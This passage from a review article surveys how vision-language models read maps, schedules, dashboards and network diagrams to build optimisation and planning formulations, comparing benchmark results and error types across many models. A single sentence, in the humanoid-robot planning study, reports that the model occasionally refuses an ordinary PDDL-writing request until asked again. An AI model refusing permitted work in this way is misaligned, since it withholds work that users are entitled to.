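People did much better than either model when the map was the only source. On metro maps, adding the table made the task harder for people but improved both models' scores, and GPT-5.5 Instant overtook the human participants, who were the researchers themselves. Shang and colleagues suggest that the table helped because it listed the station names as text, so the models didn't have to read them from a crowded image. The questions also changed when the table was added, so the names may not explain the whole gain. Even so, anyone who has a list of depots or stations should probably supply it with the map.

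On the simpler tourist maps, the table lowered the models' scores. Reading was less of an obstacle there, and the models apparently had more trouble weighing several attributes.

Maps with legends, scales and shaded regions have their own benchmarks. *FRIEDA* (2025) asks questions that combine these elements, often across several maps, and found that the eleven models it tested were persistently weak at answering them. *CartoMapQA* (Ung, Legaspi and colleagues, 2025) has separate tasks for recognising features, interpreting scale and giving directions. Both benchmarks score answers to questions rather than a complete distance or coverage table.

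### Schedules and timelines

A scheduling problem needs the duration of each task, the machine or person that can do it, and the rules about task order. It may also need release times, deadlines and periods when a machine is unavailable. A common source is the Gantt chart, which has a row for each machine, person or job and a horizontal bar for each task. The bar's left end marks the start of the task, its length shows the duration, and its colour often identifies the job.

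When the bars have no printed times, the model has to measure where each one starts and ends. If a week is 840 pixels wide, an hour is 5 pixels and a pixel is 12 minutes, so an error of one pixel at each end can make a duration wrong by 24 minutes.

Even a small error can make two tasks overlap. Tasks with start times $s_1$ and $s_2$ and end times $e_1$ and $e_2$ overlap if

$$s_1 < e_2 \quad \text{and} \quad s_2 < e_1.$$

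Suppose one task ends at 10:00 and the next starts on the same machine at the same time. If the model reads the first task's bar as one pixel too long, the extracted times overlap by 12 minutes. A solver that treats those times as fixed will report that no valid schedule exists.

A Gantt chart also doesn't show which facts are rules. It usually shows an existing plan, while the solver needs the requirements behind it. If job A comes before job B on a machine, B may depend on A, or the planner may just have put A first. Turning every visible order into a constraint would fix the old plan in place and leave the solver nothing to improve, but leaving out a real dependency could produce a schedule that can't work. Similarly, a gap between bars may mean that the machine is under maintenance or only that it is idle. Reading the bars perfectly doesn't resolve these ambiguities, so the rules have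 to come from the text or from a person.

Timetables and rotas look more like tables, and they often use small symbols to show conditions. A symbol beside a departure may mean that the train doesn't run on Sundays. If the model copies all the departure times but omits the symbol, the solver may send a passenger to a train that isn't running.

There is little evidence on how well models extract schedules. The operation charts in MM-OptBench give processing times as printed numbers, so they don't test measurement. *Lost in Time* (2025) tested early models on pictures of clocks and calendars. OpenAI's o1 did well on the calendar questions, though models in general had trouble with clock hands and with arithmetic on dates. Answering a calendar question is also very different from extracting a full rota. *Qianfan-VL* (2025) shows its model extracting every match from a sports calendar, but we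 can't tell from a single showcase example how often it would succeed.

Horizontal bar charts offer indirect evidence about Gantt charts, for which no comparable score exists. In Carstensen's test, all six models scored 6.3 to 25.3 points lower on horizontal bar charts than on line and dot-line charts, although the two groups contained different data. The horizontal bars all start at the axis, so the model has only one end to measure. Bars in a Gantt chart can start anywhere, which should make them harder to read, if anything.

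### Joining the panels of a dashboard

A dashboard may contain a table, a chart and a map, so it brings together the reading errors of each. It also adds the problem of joining them. Consider a power company deciding how much electricity to generate at three plants between 18:00 and 19:00. Its dashboard has three panels:

- A bar chart prints the cost of each plant in euros per megawatt-hour: North 20, South 35, East 60.
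- A table lists capacities in gigawatts, in alphabetical order: East 0.10, North 0.20, South 0.15.
- A line chart shows demand through the day on an axis from 0 to 500 MW, with a label every 50 MW. Demand between 18:00 and 19:00 is 360 MW, but the chart doesn't print that value.

The model has to match the plants by name, convert gigawatts to megawatts and measure the demand for the right hour. If $p_N$, $p_S$ and $p_E$ are the plants' outputs in megawatts, the problem is

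$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise} \quad & 20p_N + 35p_S + 60p_E \\
\text{subject to} \quad & p_N + p_S + p_E = 360, \\
& 0 \le p_N \le 200, \quad 0 \le p_S \le 150, \quad 0 \le p_E \le 100.
\end{aligned}
$$

The solution uses the cheapest plants first, taking 200 MW from North, 150 MW from South and the remaining 10 MW from East, at a cost of €9,850 for the hour. Each of the following mistakes leads to a different result.

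| Mistake | North | South | East | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 150 | 10 | Meets demand for €9,850 |
| Reads demand as the nearest label, 350 MW | 200 | 150 | 0 | 10 MW short |
| Uses demand an hour earlier, 320 MW | 200 | 120 | 0 | 40 MW short |
| Matches costs and capacities by row, not by name | 100 | 200 | 60 | South would need 50 MW more than it has |
| Treats the capacities as 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10 MW | – | – | – | Solver finds no plan |

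Only the unit error produces a visible failure. With the other three, the solver still receives a consistent problem and returns a plausible answer. To make these errors easier to trace, an extraction program can store every number with its plant, quantity, unit, period and source panel, and join two numbers only when their labels match. North's capacity would then be stored as (North, capacity, MW, 18:00–19:00, table) = 200, with the converted unit recorded.

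Filters can cause the same kind of mistake. Someone may have limited the demand chart to household customers, or set it to yesterday while the capacity table shows today. The numbers on the chart are then correct, but for the wrong customers or the wrong day. The only sign of the filter may be a small box at the top of the page, which may apply to one panel or to all of them.

Other values appear only when a user points at a mark or clicks on it. Suppose that pointing at East reveals a minimum output of 50 MW whenever the plant is running. North and South can supply only 350 MW between them, so East has to run, and the plan with 10 MW from East is impossible. The best plan becomes 200 MW from North, 110 MW from South and 50 MW from East, and costs €10,850. No model could find the 50 MW minimum in a screenshot taken before the user pointed at East. It would need the underlying data or the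 ability to operate the dashboard.

*DashboardQA* (2025) tests whether agents can answer questions by clicking, filtering and moving through interactive dashboards. Even the strongest agents had serious difficulty locating the right element, planning a sequence of actions and reading what appeared. These results date from August 2025 and are a weak guide to current agents, which have improved quickly at operating software.

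*Show Me the Answer* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed screenshots to study a narrower skill, drawing a box around the part of a dashboard that contains the answer to a given question. This task separates choosing the right panel from finding the right mark inside it. The box would help a person check where a number came from, but a correct box doesn't guarantee a correct value. The question-answering benchmark ChartQAPro includes some dashboards, and Garre and colleagues put the best score on it at 72% in July 2026. That score covers all the chart types in the benchmark and allows numerical errors of up to 5%.

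*DashArena* (2026) tests whether models can create dashboards rather than read them. It mentions another benchmark, Dashboard2Code, in which models rebuild a static dashboard from its picture. Rebuilding a dashboard requires more complete extraction than answering a question about it, but two rebuilt panels can each look right even when their data cover different periods.

None of these tests measures how often a model joins several panels into one correct set of instance data. MM-OptBench requires this for its planning dashboards, but its scores don't separate joining errors from misread values or faulty constraints. A direct test would give models a dashboard like the one in the power example and compare every joined record, including its unit and period, with the data that produced the panels.

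## From extracted data to formulation and code

Once a model has copied every number correctly and combined the data from every panel, it still has to choose the decision variables, write the constraints and objective, and turn them into a program. Sometimes this takes only a few lines, as in the previous section's power example, which needed one equation and three capacity limits. Scheduling takes more work because its central rule doesn't appear in the figure.

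### Formulating the job-shop problem

The three-job scheduling problem from MM-OptBench has nine operations, each with a machine and a duration. Let $s_{j,k}$ be the start time of operation $k$ of job $j$, $p_{j,k}$ its duration, and $C$ the time when everything is finished. The reference formulation that Li and colleagues provide minimises $C$ subject to

$$s_{j,k+1} \ge s_{j,k} + p_{j,k}, \qquad C \ge s_{j,k} + p_{j,k}.$$

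These constraints put each job's operations in order and make $C$ at least as late as every finishing time. They don't stop two operations from using the same machine at once. For that, one operation has to finish before the other starts, and it doesn't matter which goes first. A single linear inequality can't express this choice, so the formulation adds a variable $y_{ab}$ for every pair of operations $a$ and $b$ on the same machine. It equals 1 if $a$ goes first and 0 if $b$ does. With a large constant $H$,

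$$s_a + p_a \le s_b + H(1 - y_{ab}), \qquad s_b + p_b \le s_a + H y_{ab}.$$

When $y_{ab} = 1$, the left inequality makes $b$ wait for $a$, and the $H$ term makes the right inequality hold automatically. When $y_{ab} = 0$, the right inequality makes $a$ wait for $b$, and the left one holds automatically. Here $H = 48$, the total of all processing times, is large enough.

Each of the three machines has three operations, which form three pairs, so the problem needs nine of these variables. Nothing in the chart corresponds to them. Ten jobs that each visit eight machines would need 45 × 8 = 360 variables.

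A small mistake can disable the non-overlap rule without causing an error message. If a model writes $H(1 - y_{ab})$ in both inequalities, setting $y_{ab} = 0$ switches both off, and the solver will do so whenever that shortens the schedule. As a result, no job waits, and J2 and J3 both occupy machine 3 from time 1 to time 6.

That impossible schedule finishes at 21, the length of the longest job. This happens to be the correct optimum, so the faulty program would count as solver-correct on this problem. If the last operation of J3 took 3 units of time instead of 8, the correct answer would be 20 and the faulty program would return 16, exposing the mistake.

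A program can also have the right constraints but a poor search method. For example, placing the jobs one at a time in numerical order, with each operation in the earliest free slot on its machine, gives a valid schedule that finishes at 36 instead of 21. It is an error to return such a heuristic result as the optimum.

### Common formulation errors

Two projects on optimisation problems stated in text describe many more ways to get a formulation wrong. *OptArgus* (2026) gives a detailed list of errors in variables and constraints, and *AlphaOPT* (2025) describes a library of lessons drawn from language models' mistakes. The table applies four of these errors to problems from earlier sections, assuming the model has read all the data correctly.

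| Error | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Treating a yes-or-no choice as continuous | The knapsack may hold two-thirds of item C | Value of 14 instead of 13 |
| Leaving out a balance constraint | Flow that enters B or C need not leave it | Maximum flow of 9 instead of 7 |
| Writing a limit as an equality | Every power plant must run at full capacity | 450 MW for a demand of 360 MW, so no plan exists |
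| Encoding task order wrongly | An operation waits for the previous one to start, not to finish | Finishing time of 20 instead of 21 |

Language models can make mistakes in formulation and code even when no image is involved. According to *AlphaOPT*, they make more mistakes in the mathematics than in the code, especially with constraints that link several variables or stages and with balances over a whole system. Training seems to change the mix of errors. *Automated Optimization Modeling via a Localizable Error-Driven Perspective* (2026) compares a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after training on optimization modeling problems. Basic errors, such as the wrong type of variable, became less common. The main remaining errors were omitted variables or constraints and trouble with advanced techniques, such as approximating a curve by straight segments.

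### Two diagnostics for failed attempts

Li and colleagues applied MM-OptBench's two diagnostics to one typical run of the six general-purpose models, which together failed 3,302 of 4,680 attempts. After each failure, the model transcribed the data in a separate extraction query, and software compared the transcript with the stored record. The data were wrong in 62.1% of these failures and matched in 32.7%. The remaining 5.2% had no usable answer, mostly because the output was incomplete or malformed, or the query was interrupted or never ran.

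The other diagnostic, oracle reading, covers all 780 problems. Replacing the figures with the correct data as text raised the share of problems solved from 29.4% to 51.7%. The table gives the results for each model, calculated from the published failure counts. These scores come from a single run, so they differ slightly from the five-run averages given earlier.

| Model | Solved from text and figures (%) | Solved with data supplied (%) | Gain (points) | Failures with wrong extracted data (%) |
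|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 53.1 | 74.2 | 21 | 82.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 51.5 | 69.1 | 18 | 64.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.8 | 67.7 | 44 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 18.1 | 42.8 | 25 | 53.7 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 16.5 | 31.3 | 15 | 51.9 |
| GLM-4.5V | 13.6 | 25.3 | 12 | 55.3 |
| All six | 29.4 | 51.7 | 22 | 62.1 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 seems to formulate problems well but have trouble reading figures. It scored 28 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview when it had to use the figures, but only 1.4 points below when the data was supplied. The model is subject to Anthropic's older, lower limit on image size, which may be part of the reason, but Li and colleagues didn't test this.

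Qwen3-VL-Plus scored only slightly below Claude on the original task, but 25 points below it when both were given the data. Even with the data, GLM-4.5V failed three-quarters of the problems and Qwen-VL-Max failed more than two-thirds, so better reading alone would not have made either model useful. Qwen-VL-Max was at some disadvantage because it ran with no reasoning mode switched on and a quarter of the other models' output limit.

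Dividing each model's original score by its score with the data supplied gives a rough estimate of how often the model reads a problem well enough, given that it could formulate it. The ratio is about 75% for Gemini, 72% for GPT-5.4, 54% for GLM-4.5V, 53% for Qwen-VL-Max, 42% for Qwen3-VL-Plus and 35% for Claude. It is probably too high for the weakest models, because the problems they can formulate tend to be easy ones with simpler figures. But it suggests that GPT-5.4 reads much better than its 82.0% in the last column might imply. That percentage is high because GPT-5.4 makes relatively few other mistakes, and it applies to only 366 failures, compared with 674 for GLM-4.5V.

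On network problems, GPT-5.4's weakest family, supplying the data raised its score from 38.7% to 88.0%, while Gemini's rose from 68.7% to 86.7%.

The extraction query found wrong data in 2,049 failures (62.1%), but supplying the correct data reduced the number of failures by only 1,043, about a third of the original total. The 62.1% is therefore a poor estimate of the share of failures that perfect reading would fix, evidently because many problems have more than one obstacle. GLM-4.5V extracted wrong data for 373 of its failed problems but had only 91 fewer failures when given the correct data. Claude extracted wrong data for 450 and had 342 fewer failures.

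### Failures that remain with the correct data

With the data supplied, the six models still failed 2,259 times. The table divides these failures by cause.

| Model | Wrong formulation or solving method | Code crashed or timed out | No usable program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 129 | 60 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 180 | 47 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 128 | 63 | 61 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 315 | 88 | 43 |
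| Qwen-VL-Max | 260 | 203 | 73 |
| GLM-4.5V | 324 | 223 | 36 |
| All six | 1,336 | 684 | 239 |

About 59% of the failures came from a wrong formulation or solving method. These are the most dangerous failures because the program runs and may return a plausible plan. The category includes both formulations with missing constraints and methods that rely on heuristics or incomplete searches, so the counts don't show which was more common.

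The other 41% are easier to notice. A program may crash because of a missing import or a bad index, or it may lack the `solve()` function that the benchmark calls. Claude had almost exactly as many formulation and method errors as GPT-5.4, but five times as many unusable programs. If Claude's 61 unusable programs had all been usable and correct, it would have solved 75.5% of the problems, slightly more than GPT-5.4. That is an upper limit, since some may also have contained mathematical errors.

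### What the diagnostics can't show

Because the extraction query is a second reading, its answer doesn't prove whether the failed program used correct or wrong data. Even if the program used a wrong value, that value may not have affected the optimum.

The query was also used only after failures, so there is no comparison with successful attempts. If models also extracted wrong data for many of the problems they solved, the 62.1% would be weaker evidence of why they failed. Running the same query on solved problems would show how often this happens.

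Researchers could check many of the failed programs more directly. The original prompt told the models to write all the instance data into their code, so comparing the numbers in each program with the stored record would show which data the model used.

Oracle reading avoids the problem of a second reading, but the record it supplies contains more than a perfect reader would copy from the figure. It has named fields and a clear structure, which suggest how to index the variables. For some problems, it also contains derived data, such as a table of costs or a list of permitted assignments. For example, if the figure for a facility-location problem shows customers, possible sites and the area each site can serve, a model working from the figure has to calculate distances and determine which customers are in each area. If the record lists the costs and the permitted pairs, part of the formulation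 is already done. The 22-point average gain is therefore probably larger than the effect of reading errors alone.

Li and colleagues describe a further test, verified extraction, that addresses part of this problem. It gives the model its own extracted data, with its own field names and layout, but only if the data match the stored record. The test can therefore cover only problems that the model read correctly at least once, and these are likely to be easier than average.

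### Evidence from planning

Research on automated planning offers another way to separate reading from formalisation. Solving a planning problem means finding a sequence of actions, such as the moves that rearrange a stack of blocks. Researchers often write such problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which uses two files. The domain file contains the rules, including what each action requires and changes. The problem file lists the objects, the goal and the facts that hold at the start. A program called a planner then searches for a valid sequence of actions, much as a solver searches for the best solution.

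*Vision Language Models Cannot Plan, but Can They Formalize?* (He, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tests models that receive the domain file and have to write only the problem file. One test has 102 problems with real blocks, each photographed from four angles by a camera on a robot arm, and another has 150 simulated household tasks. Every problem file written by GPT-5.2 or Qwen3-VL-235B compiled, so the failures came from the files' content. The models left out true facts more often than they added false ones. In one of the GPT-5.2 set-ups, 89% of the starting facts in the files were correct, but the files contained only 80% of the facts they needed.

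These omissions are not always perception errors. A block that sits on the table with nothing on top of it needs two facts in PDDL, one for each condition. He et al. found that models often wrote only one, even though they may have perceived the block correctly. The planner then can't use any action that requires the missing fact. Qwen3-VL-235B was much worse at the starting facts than at the objects or the goal, but for GPT-5.2 that gap was mostly gone.

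The robot-planning system in *UniPlan* (2026) shows a similar pattern. It failed in about 16% of cases. In the largest share, 7.49% of all cases, the model identified the objects but misjudged their states, often by omitting a necessary fact from the file. Missed objects and misclassified relations accounted for 3.69%. *Visual Task Modeling and Automated Planning for Humanoid Robots in Education* (2026) also reports that the PDDL files are usually valid when the visual analysis is right. The model occasionally refuses, but repeating the request resolves this.

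When the rules are supplied, then, missing facts cause far more trouble than faulty code. More recent work shows that some of these errors arise after the model has looked at each image. Nguyen, Kayan and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating Perception for Multi-View Planning under Occlusion-Induced Partial Observability*, photographed stacks of blocks from the front and the side. In the ambiguous scenes, a block may appear to rest on a visible block when it rests on one hidden behind it, so the model has to combine the two views to tell which block supports it.

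They compared two ways of using the model. In one, the model combines the views and writes the full set of facts. In the other, it only lists the stacks it sees in each view. Software turns each list into claims such as "blue is on red", and an optimiser finds the arrangement that best fits the claims without putting two blocks in the same place. The optimiser gives extra weight to claims about blocks whose neighbours are undisputed. The table shows the percentage of problems for which the planner found a valid plan.

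| Scenes | Gemma 4 31B writes the facts | Gemma 4 31B lists the stacks | Gemini 3.1 Pro writes the facts | Gemini 3.1 Pro lists the stacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous depth | 0 | 97 | 71 | 100 |
| 6 blocks | 62 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 blocks | 2 | 22 | 93 | 100 |
| 40 blocks | 0 | 1 | 89 | 90 |
| 100 blocks | 0 | 0 | 3 | 84 |

In the ambiguous scenes, the two views gave conflicting positions for 31% of the blocks, and one of the two positions was always correct. When Gemma and a Qwen model had to combine the views themselves, they chose the right position only 50% to 61% of the time. Gemini chose correctly more than 90% of the time, but that still wasn't enough for many problems, since a single wrong position can spoil the plan. The optimiser chose correctly at least 99.8% of the time.

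In the largest scenes, most errors were omissions. Given 100 blocks, Gemma listed only about 10% of the positions, though 92% of those were correct. The number of blocks may not be the only cause, because larger scenes also had smaller blocks with less legible labels. Gemini still found 98.9% of the positions, so its fall to 3% when it wrote the facts itself must come mostly from combining the views or writing out the result, which is longer and more complicated than a list of stacks.

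Nguyen and colleagues could leave so much to software because they knew in advance the simple rules that blocks obey. The same division of work could suit a dashboard, with the model reading each panel separately and software joining the records, provided someone has specified how the panels relate.

### Writing the rules as well as the facts

MM-OptBench sets a harder task than these planning studies because the model gets no equivalent of a domain file and has to write the constraints itself. *Simulation to Rules* (Hao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) studied planning without a supplied domain file, using six simple grid games. A small model trained on these games described each picture in words. GPT-4o then used the description, the picture and the rules in ordinary language to write both PDDL files.

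The table compares the accuracy of the descriptions with the rate of successful plans, for games drawn in a familiar style. The last column shows the results after the system tested its files against the small model's predictions and revised them.

| Game | Descriptions exactly right (%) | Success with first files (%) | Success after revision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 100 | 88.1 | 95.2 |
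| Maze | 99.1 | 87.5 | 88.7 |
| Sokoban | 74.9 | 0.0 | 55.8 |
| Package | 100 | 0.0 | 75.2 |
| Printer | 99.9 | 7.2 | 58.7 |
| Overcooked | 99.2 | 1.1 | 46.2 |

GPT-4o started with almost perfect descriptions in the Package, Printer and Overcooked games but still nearly always failed. These games have more kinds of object and more complicated actions than FrozenLake and Maze. Even moving left in FrozenLake requires the target square to be immediately to the left and not a hole in the ice. If the file leaves out either condition, the planner may return a plan that breaks the rules.

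The near-zero scores partly reflect the design of the test. Hao and colleagues used each set of rules for 100 new pictures, so one faulty rule could spoil all 100 results. GPT-4o is also an old model, and the stronger models in MM-OptBench wrote correct constraints for most problems when they had the data. Reuse can also help an organisation that solves the same kind of problem every day. A specialist could write and check the formulation once, and the vision-language model would only have to extract each day's data.

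## Adding a diagram to a text description

In MM-OptBench, Li and colleagues put most of the numbers only in the figures, so a model has to read the figures. Working documents often give the same data twice. An email may list every pipeline with its capacity, and the attached network diagram may show the same pipelines and capacities. The diagram adds no new data, but it could help a model see how the parts of the problem fit together. It also makes the input longer and gives the model a second copy of every number to misread.

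### One network in two forms

GOBench, the source of the four-node example, tests models with a text that lists every arrow in a network and its capacity, either alone or with a diagram. Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 directed networks with 5 to 20 nodes and 6 to 113 arrows, and tested models on 100 of them.

One of the networks has ten cities and 21 routes, and the task is to find how much can flow from Beijing to Manila. The text lists one route per line, and the diagram shows numbered points joined by curved, coloured arrows. The answer is 7, because only two routes enter Manila, one from Beijing with a capacity of 6 and one from Jakarta with a capacity of 1, and both can be full. In the diagram, the two arrowheads meet at the same point, while someone reading the list has to check all 21 lines to find them. A redundant diagram could help a model reason about the problem in this way,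 but a solver needs only the list.

Chen and colleagues treat the four outputs described earlier as successive stages: the numbered cities, the network, the program (in AMPL, a language for optimisation problems) and the model's own solution. The model works out that solution without running its program, so the last stage tests reasoning.

### The published results

The table shows how many of the 100 maximum-flow problems passed the last stage. For those that passed, it also shows the average gap between the model's total flow $z$ and the optimum $z^*$, calculated as $|z - z^*| / \max(1, |z^*|)$. All the models date from 2025, and their makers have since replaced them.

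| Model | Passed, text only | Passed, text and diagram | Gap, text only | Gap, text and diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | 64 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5 | 80 | 96 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 100 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 96 | 98 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89 | 89 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 4 | 15 | 0.79 | 2.81 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, fine-tuned | 78 | 35 | 1.15 | 0.85 |
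| Qwen3-VL-2B, fine-tuned | 5 | 6 | 0.88 | 0.41 |

Chen and colleagues measure the cost of the diagram with a ratio that they call the Visual Inference Penalty:

$$\text{VIP}_{\text{tok}} = \frac{\text{average tokens with text and diagram}}{\text{average tokens with text only}}.$$

The fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B used an average of about 4,300 input and output tokens per problem without the diagram and 11,000 with it, 2.6 times as many. This ratio does not account for failed attempts. Dividing each average by the share of problems that passed gives about 5,500 tokens per passed problem without the diagram and 31,400 with it, nearly six times as many.

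Chen and colleagues conclude from these results that diagrams often help the strongest models but hurt several weaker ones. They call the harmful case a "Visual Paradox", which they define as a cost ratio above 1 combined with a drop of more than two percentage points in the share of problems passing the last stage.

Only the fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B meets that definition on maximum flow. Before fine-tuning, it did better with the diagram. Fine-tuning raised its text score from 4 to 78, but its diagram-only score rose less, from 15 to 35, so the diagram became a handicap as the model became more capable. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that diagrams mainly hurt weak models.

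An appendix repeats the test on 100 shortest-path problems.

| Model | Passed first stage, text → both | Passed last stage, text → both | Tokens, text → both | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | 99 → 99 | 99 → 99 | 2,890 → 3,129 | 1.08 |
| GPT-5 | 98 → 97 | 98 → 97 | 2,846 → 3,033 | 1.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 → 100 | 99 → 96 | 2,195 → 3,690 | 1.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77 → 44 | 64 → 36 | 1,249 → 2,961 | 2.37 |

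The results for Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both meet the definition of harm here. Claude's score fell by only three problems. Even if the diagram made three right answers wrong and no wrong answers right, a split that uneven would occur by chance a quarter of the time. Gemini's drop is too large to dismiss as chance, but nearly all of it happened at the first stage. Among answers that passed that stage, the share that also passed the last stage was 83% without the diagram and 82% with it.

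Grok-4 and GPT-5 had little room to improve on shortest paths, so we can't tell from their results whether adding a diagram helps strong models. The effect can depend on the task. Adding the diagram left Gemini's pass rate unchanged on maximum flow but nearly halved it on shortest paths.

### What it takes to pass a stage

The second stage checks only that the model returned a network in the expected format, not that the network is correct. The first stage works the same way. Chen and colleagues' software compares the arrows and capacities with the true ones, but a model can get them wrong and still pass. At the third stage, the program only has to compile.

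Chen and colleagues describe the last stage as a check that the flow is feasible, meaning that it respects every capacity and balance constraint. However, in their uncertainty analysis they count any solution in a readable format as a pass, and they explain that this follows the main table. The published gaps also suggest that a solution could pass without being feasible. A feasible flow has a total between zero and the optimum, so its gap is at most 1. In the four-node example, where the optimum is 7, sending nothing gives a gap of 1. Yet Kimi K2, a text-only model with 100 passes out of 100, had an average gap of 1.31, so some of its solutions must have been infeasible or had a stated total that didn't match their flows.

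Claude Sonnet 4 also passed all 100 problems, but one of its logged answers sends 16 units along an arrow with a capacity of 13 and another 10 along an arrow that doesn't exist.

Grok-4's rise from 64 to 100 is therefore evidence that it returned more complete answers with the diagram, not that it solved 36 more problems. The quality of its solutions hardly changed. The 95% interval for its average gap is 0.04–0.17 without the diagram and 0.03–0.12 with it. Claude's solutions look worse with the diagram, but its intervals also overlap, at 0.40–0.81 without it and 0.45–1.22 with it. Comparing the gaps problem by problem would measure the diagram's effect more precisely.

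A better test of specification recovery would take the data from each AMPL program, put them into a reference formulation and solve it. The benchmark's software can do this, but the tables comparing the two kinds of input use the gap in the model's own solution instead.

### Missing and unfinished answers

With text alone, Grok-4 failed 36 maximum-flow problems and GPT-5 failed 20, all at the first stage, which only requires numbering the cities in the order given. Both models very likely understood this step, because the shortest-path problems begin with it too, and Grok-4 passed it there 99 times and GPT-5 98 times, also from text alone.

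The city numbers are also the first line of the answer, so they should still be present if a model runs out of tokens while writing the network or the program. A failure at the first stage therefore suggests that the model returned no usable answer, perhaps because it used all its tokens on reasoning, the request timed out, or the format was wrong from the start.

Grok-4's response times give this explanation some support. Their standard deviation was 163 seconds without the diagram and 70 seconds with it, so some text-only runs may have been very long. GPT-5's response times varied about equally with and without the diagram. If the diagram did help Grok-4 finish sooner, that is a real benefit, but a larger token allowance or a second attempt might have had the same effect.

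Unfinished answers can be common. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) asked small open models to solve maximum-flow problems and describe how they had used the input. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3.5 9B reached the 8,192-token limit without answering in 64.8% of cases and got stuck repeating itself in another 12.0%.

The fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B in GOBench, by contrast, always passed the first stage and failed only at later ones. Chen and colleagues looked separately at the answers it finished within its 4,096-token output limit.

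| | Text only | Text and diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Answers finished within the limit (%) | 86 | 44 |
| Finished answers with a readable network (%) | 86.0 | 93.2 |
| Finished answers with a program that compiles (%) | 86.0 | 75.0 |
| Finished answers that passed the last stage (%) | 80.2 | 59.1 |

These percentages correspond to 69 finished answers that passed the last stage without the diagram and 26 with it, a loss of 43. The diagram caused 42 more answers to hit the limit. If those had passed at either rate in the bottom row, there would have been 25 to 34 more passes, so unfinished answers account for most of the loss but not all of it. The remaining loss may be an underestimate, because the 44 problems that the model finished with the diagram were probably easier than average.

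This split between causes is only approximate, because its figures don't fully match the main results. The finished text-only answers include 74 programs that compile, so even if all 14 unfinished ones also compiled, the total would be 88, compared with 91 in the main results. The two analyses must have used different runs or different counting rules.

### Newer models on maximum flow

Javadov and colleagues also ran a more recent test of diagrams, scored on whether the answers were correct. They used 128 maximum-flow problems from IsoBench, a public collection from 2024 that presents each problem in equivalent forms. They gave ten models each problem twice, once as an adjacency matrix written as text and once with a drawing added, with reasoning modes off.

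| Model | Correct, matrix (%) | Correct, matrix and drawing (%) | Net change (problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 81.3 | 62.5 | −24 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 96.1 | 91.4 | −6 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 89.8 | 85.9 | −5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100.0 | 97.7 | −3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 95.3 | −2 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 99.2 | 97.7 | −2 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100.0 | 99.2 | −1 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 71.9 | 71.1 | −1 |
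| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 96.9 | 98.4 | +2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 26.6 | 59.4 | +42 |

The drawing lowered the scores of eight models, but seven of them solved only one to six fewer problems. Several had almost no room to improve, because they could already solve nearly every problem from the matrix.

The two large changes are harder to explain by the models' general strength. GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the two commercial models, lost the most. Unfinished answers can't be the main reason, because at least 96.9% of its answers were usable in every condition. Qwen3.5 9B gained the most, even though it finished fewer answers with the drawing. It had unusual trouble with the matrix and was the only model to score higher from the drawing alone than from the matrix alone. A redundant diagram may be most useful to a model that can't make good use of the text.

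The wording of the request also mattered. When Javadov and colleagues asked the models to assess how they had used each input, Gemma 4 E4B's score with both inputs fell from 85.9% to 37.5%, while its score with the matrix alone barely changed. The request was more demanding when both inputs were present, so the drawing may not be the only cause of the drop.

### Tasks where a diagram helps

Diagrams give better results when a model must reason over a small graph to answer questions. In Didimo and colleagues' experiments with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the average score was 0.86 out of 1 when the models were given a text list of connections. Adding a straight-line drawing raised the average to 0.87, and adding an orthogonal one raised it to 0.88.

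Most of the small gain came from tasks that involve following connections. With the orthogonal drawing, the score for finding the neighbours shared by two nodes rose from 0.93 to 0.97, and the score for finding a shortest path rose from 0.95 to 0.97. Scores did not improve on two harder tasks, finding the largest fully connected group and the smallest set of nodes that touches every edge.

Changing the prompt could raise scores more than adding a drawing, and with fewer tokens. On the shared-neighbour task, GPT-4o scored 0.75 with a plain prompt and text alone. Adding the orthogonal drawing raised this to 0.93 and used about 1,200 tokens per question. Asking the model to work step by step from the text gave a perfect score with about 610 tokens.

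The size of the graph matters too. *Graph Visualizations in Prompts for Knowledge Graph Question Answering* compares text alone with text plus a drawing of the graph on 1,500 questions about people, places and events. The text lists each fact as two items joined by a relation, like a labelled arrow. Averaged over six models, including Gemini 3 Flash, adding the drawing raised F1 by 1.85 points. The gain was 4.65 points with at most seven facts, 0.47 with 8 to 25, and 0.28 with more than 25.

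In one example, Qwen3.5-35B had to name the team that baseball player Pudge Rodriguez played for and that won the 2003 World Series. From text alone, it answered the Texas Rangers, the team at the end of six of the twelve retrieved chains of facts. With a diagram, it correctly answered the Miami Marlins, the only team linked to both Rodriguez and the 2003 title. In another example, a crowded diagram made the same model abandon a correct answer.

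Dividing the facts among several diagrams, one for each chain, raised F1 by 3.03 points for this model, slightly more than the gain from a single hierarchical diagram. The study found no clear difference in how much smaller and larger models gained from a diagram.

In these questions, the drawing mainly helped models reject irrelevant facts. But every listed arrow in a flow problem belongs in the specification, so a drawing may help less with recovering it. Zhou and colleagues' results for tables, described earlier, also suggest this, since adding an image to the text helped more with reasoning than with look-ups.

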